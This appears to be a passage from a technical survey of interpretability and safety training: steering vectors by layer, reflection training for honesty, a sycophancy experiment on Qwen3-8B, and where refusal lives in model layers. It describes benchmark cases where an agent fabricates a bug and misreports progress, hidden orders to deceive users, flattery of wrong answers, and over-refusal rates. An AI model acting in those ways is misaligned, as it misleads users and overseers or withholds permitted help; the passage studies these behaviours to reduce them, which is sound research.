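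A steering vector that works at one layer may be useless at another. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) followed the effect of early steering vectors through later layers. The resulting changes were nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for those layers, so the early vectors weren't just producing the later ones indirectly.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the token position. *Line of Sight* (2025) found that, in models that process images, steering at the image tokens had less effect in later layers. Erasing those tokens after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's text, probably because the model had already moved the information it needed to other positions. A failed intervention at the image tokens would therefore be weak evidence that the model wasn't using the image.

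### Training on a reflection that the model never has to write

Training can also change what enters the workspace. Anthropic's researchers expected that if a model reasons with concepts it is ready to talk about, teaching it to talk about honesty should affect its behavior even when nobody asks it to. Their method, counterfactual reflection training, works as follows:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 begins 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, and the researchers cut each transcript at a random turn. In some transcripts the model has already done something wrong, and in others it might be about to.
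2. They add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The model writes a reflection of two to four paragraphs about the situation, guided by twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave.
4. The researchers delete the principles and train the model only on the words of the reflection. They never train it on a better action.

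The reflection comes after the transcript, so the model can predict it better by processing the transcript differently. For example, it might represent "honest" while reading about a failed test. It could then do the same in a similar situation, even when no question follows.

The researchers tested this on two benchmarks without asking the model for a reflection. One benchmark had 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and inserted one itself, and the model had to write a progress report. The other had 100 short role-plays in which the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Scores ranged from 0, if the model openly disclosed the problem, to 1, if it fully deceived the user.

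Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more common in the trained model's readout before it began to answer. To find out whether they mattered, the researchers removed the lens vectors for 176 such words on the first benchmark and 63 on the second:

| | Fabricated bugs | Hidden orders to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original model, words removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
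| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained model, words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The share of the improvement that the removal undid is

(trained score with words removed − trained score) / (original score − trained score)

This gives 0.15 / 0.18, or 83%, for fabricated bugs and 0.18 / 0.33, or 55%, for hidden orders. The first figure is strong evidence that the training worked mainly through these words, because removing them didn't affect the original model.

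The second figure probably overstates their role. Removing the words also made the original model 0.10 worse, so part of the trained model's decline may be unrelated to the training. With the words removed from both models, the trained one still scored 0.25 better, which is 76% of its original lead, so by this measure the removal undid only 24% of the improvement.

The rest must come from something the removal missed. The researchers chose words about ethics and reflection by hand, and the trained model may also rely on other concepts, such as a professional's duty to a client. Some concepts may take several tokens to express. The training may also have changed computation outside the workspace. Removing every word that became more common, not just those on the ethics list, would help separate these possibilities.

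A small experiment on Qwen3-8B found a side effect that these honesty scores would not reveal. The researchers first fine-tuned the model to praise users' answers to math problems. All the answers in training were correct, but the model then also agreed with 52% of wrong ones. They compared reflection training with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training to agree with the user regardless and then drops that instruction:

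| | Reflection training | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with wrong answers | 2% | 5% |
| Disputes correct answers | 54% | 15% |
| Agrees with wrong answers when told to always agree | 37% | 97% |
| Agrees with wrong answers after steering at layer 18 | 4% | 46% |

The model had disputed 13% of correct answers before fine-tuning, so reflection training partly replaced flattery with contradiction. Inoculation prompting avoided this, but a short instruction or a single steering vector easily brought the flattery back. Steering at layers 14 and 16 had a much smaller effect. The experiment used one model, one narrow task and one training run per method, so the trade-off may not generalize.

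### Does safety training change early, middle or late layers?

Studies of refusal reach different conclusions, largely because they measure different things. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without safety training. In one pair, copying all the feed-forward weights made the model without safety training refuse 27 of 30 harmful requests from a standard test, while copying the attention weights made it refuse 10.

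The researchers then copied feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, choosing the most useful remaining block each time. They chose layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches, on models with 28 and 32 layers. Adding more blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so a block's effect depends on which other blocks are copied. Copying all the feed-forward weights also made the first model refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests.

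In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse with three different methods, and in every case patching had its largest effect in the late layers. Both findings can be right if the weights in layers 8 to 11 help a model recognize harm and later layers turn that recognition into a refusal.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) gives some support to this division. Further fine-tuning disrupted the choice between refusing and complying, mainly in layers 20 to 26 of a 3-billion-parameter model and layers 15 to 19 of a 7-billion-parameter one, but a probe for harmful requests still scored 0.98 on both models. A model can therefore lose its tendency to refuse while still detecting that a request is harmful, much as the models in the security audits could detect an attack and follow it.

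*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) also supports using middle-to-late layers. In a 26-layer model, features of safe and unsafe behavior separated most clearly in layers 15 to 23. Safety training based on layer 15 or 20 alone worked better than training based on layer 5 or 10, and using all layers made the results worse.

The main evidence for early layers comes from *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026), a small study of Gemma 3 1B. It concludes that safety training affects early layers disproportionately compared with training on math, logic or tool use. But even safety training changed the later layers more. The similarity between the model's features before and after safety training was 0.90 at layer 7 and 0.71 at layer 22, where 1 would mean no change.

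The amount of change is also a poor guide to which layers matter. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed weights most in the upper layers, but that changes around 60% of the way through the model best predicted improvement. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found the final layers most sensitive to training, but updating only the middle layers beat standard LoRA by up to 10.2% on school math problems.

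How a model learns to refuse may matter as much as which layers change. In the Llama and Qwen models that Nguyen and colleagues trained, the refusal direction usually peaked between layers 22 and 30. When the training data included reasoning about why a request was harmful, the direction grew gradually through the network instead.

In Gemma-2-9B, that reasoning-based method let 7.9% of attacks succeed on one test, and the model refused 0.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. Training on pairs of better and worse answers stopped every attack in the same test, but the model refused 31.6% of the harmless requests. No method spread refusal over many components, preserved general ability and left the behavior easy to correct with small edits all at once.

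### Planning an intervention

Suppose a company's support assistant agrees with customers who are wrong about their bills. The readout shows "mistake" when a customer misreads a charge, so a developer considers strengthening that concept to make the assistant point out the error.

**The developer should first check that the reply depends on the concept.** One test is to swap "mistake" for "correct" in cases where the concept's measured workspace loading is high, both when the assistant replies as usual and when the model is asked directly whether the customer is right. If the swap changes the direct judgment but not the usual reply, the reply probably doesn't use the concept at those layers and positions, as with Claude's continuations of the Spanish passage. If neither changes, the swap itself may have failed.

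A change in the reply is more convincing if an equally large change to an unrelated concept doesn't produce it. The developer should also check several consequences of the concept. A model that now represents the customer as mistaken should explain the charge if asked why the bill is high, and decline a refund if asked for one. If it just outputs "mistake" in both cases, the vector is probably only making that word more likely.

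**Choosing the layers requires a sweep on the model in question.** The developer needs layers where the model has already detected the mistake but hasn't yet selected a reply. Changing "mistake" and changing the first word of the reply at each layer would help find them, because the change to "mistake" should take effect earlier. Billa's readability measure can find layers for changing the first word with little compute. Testing the chosen layers on new conversations would show whether they work beyond the examples used to choose them.

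**Side effects need their own tests.** The most important cases are customers who are right, since the Qwen model became less agreeable with everyone. Tasks that don't need the concept, such as continuing a text, breaking lines or answering exam questions, can reveal broader damage. Billa offers a way to compare settings:

steering efficiency = increase in the target's probability / change in predictions on unrelated prompts

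In Gemma-2-2B, steering arithmetic at the layer with the highest readability had an efficiency of 0.84, compared with 0.09 at the middle layer. An intervention that has some effect at the default layer can still work much better at a different one.

If well-tested single-token swaps do nothing, the developer could try a vector for the whole word or a set of related concepts, because a single-token swap can miss much of what a model represents. If those fail too, the assistant may be agreeing out of habit, without using its judgment of the customer, and the developer should consider training the weights. Reflection training is risky in that case, because on the fabrication benchmark it worked mainly through the workspace. Examples of good replies train the behavior directly, and they should include both customers who are right and customers who are wrong.

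The developer should rebuild any steering vectors after training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that layer 11 remained the best layer for extracting a refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B after post-training, but that the base model's direction worked less well in the fully post-trained version. The developer could also test how easily the old behavior returns by telling the trained assistant to agree with everyone and steering it toward agreement.
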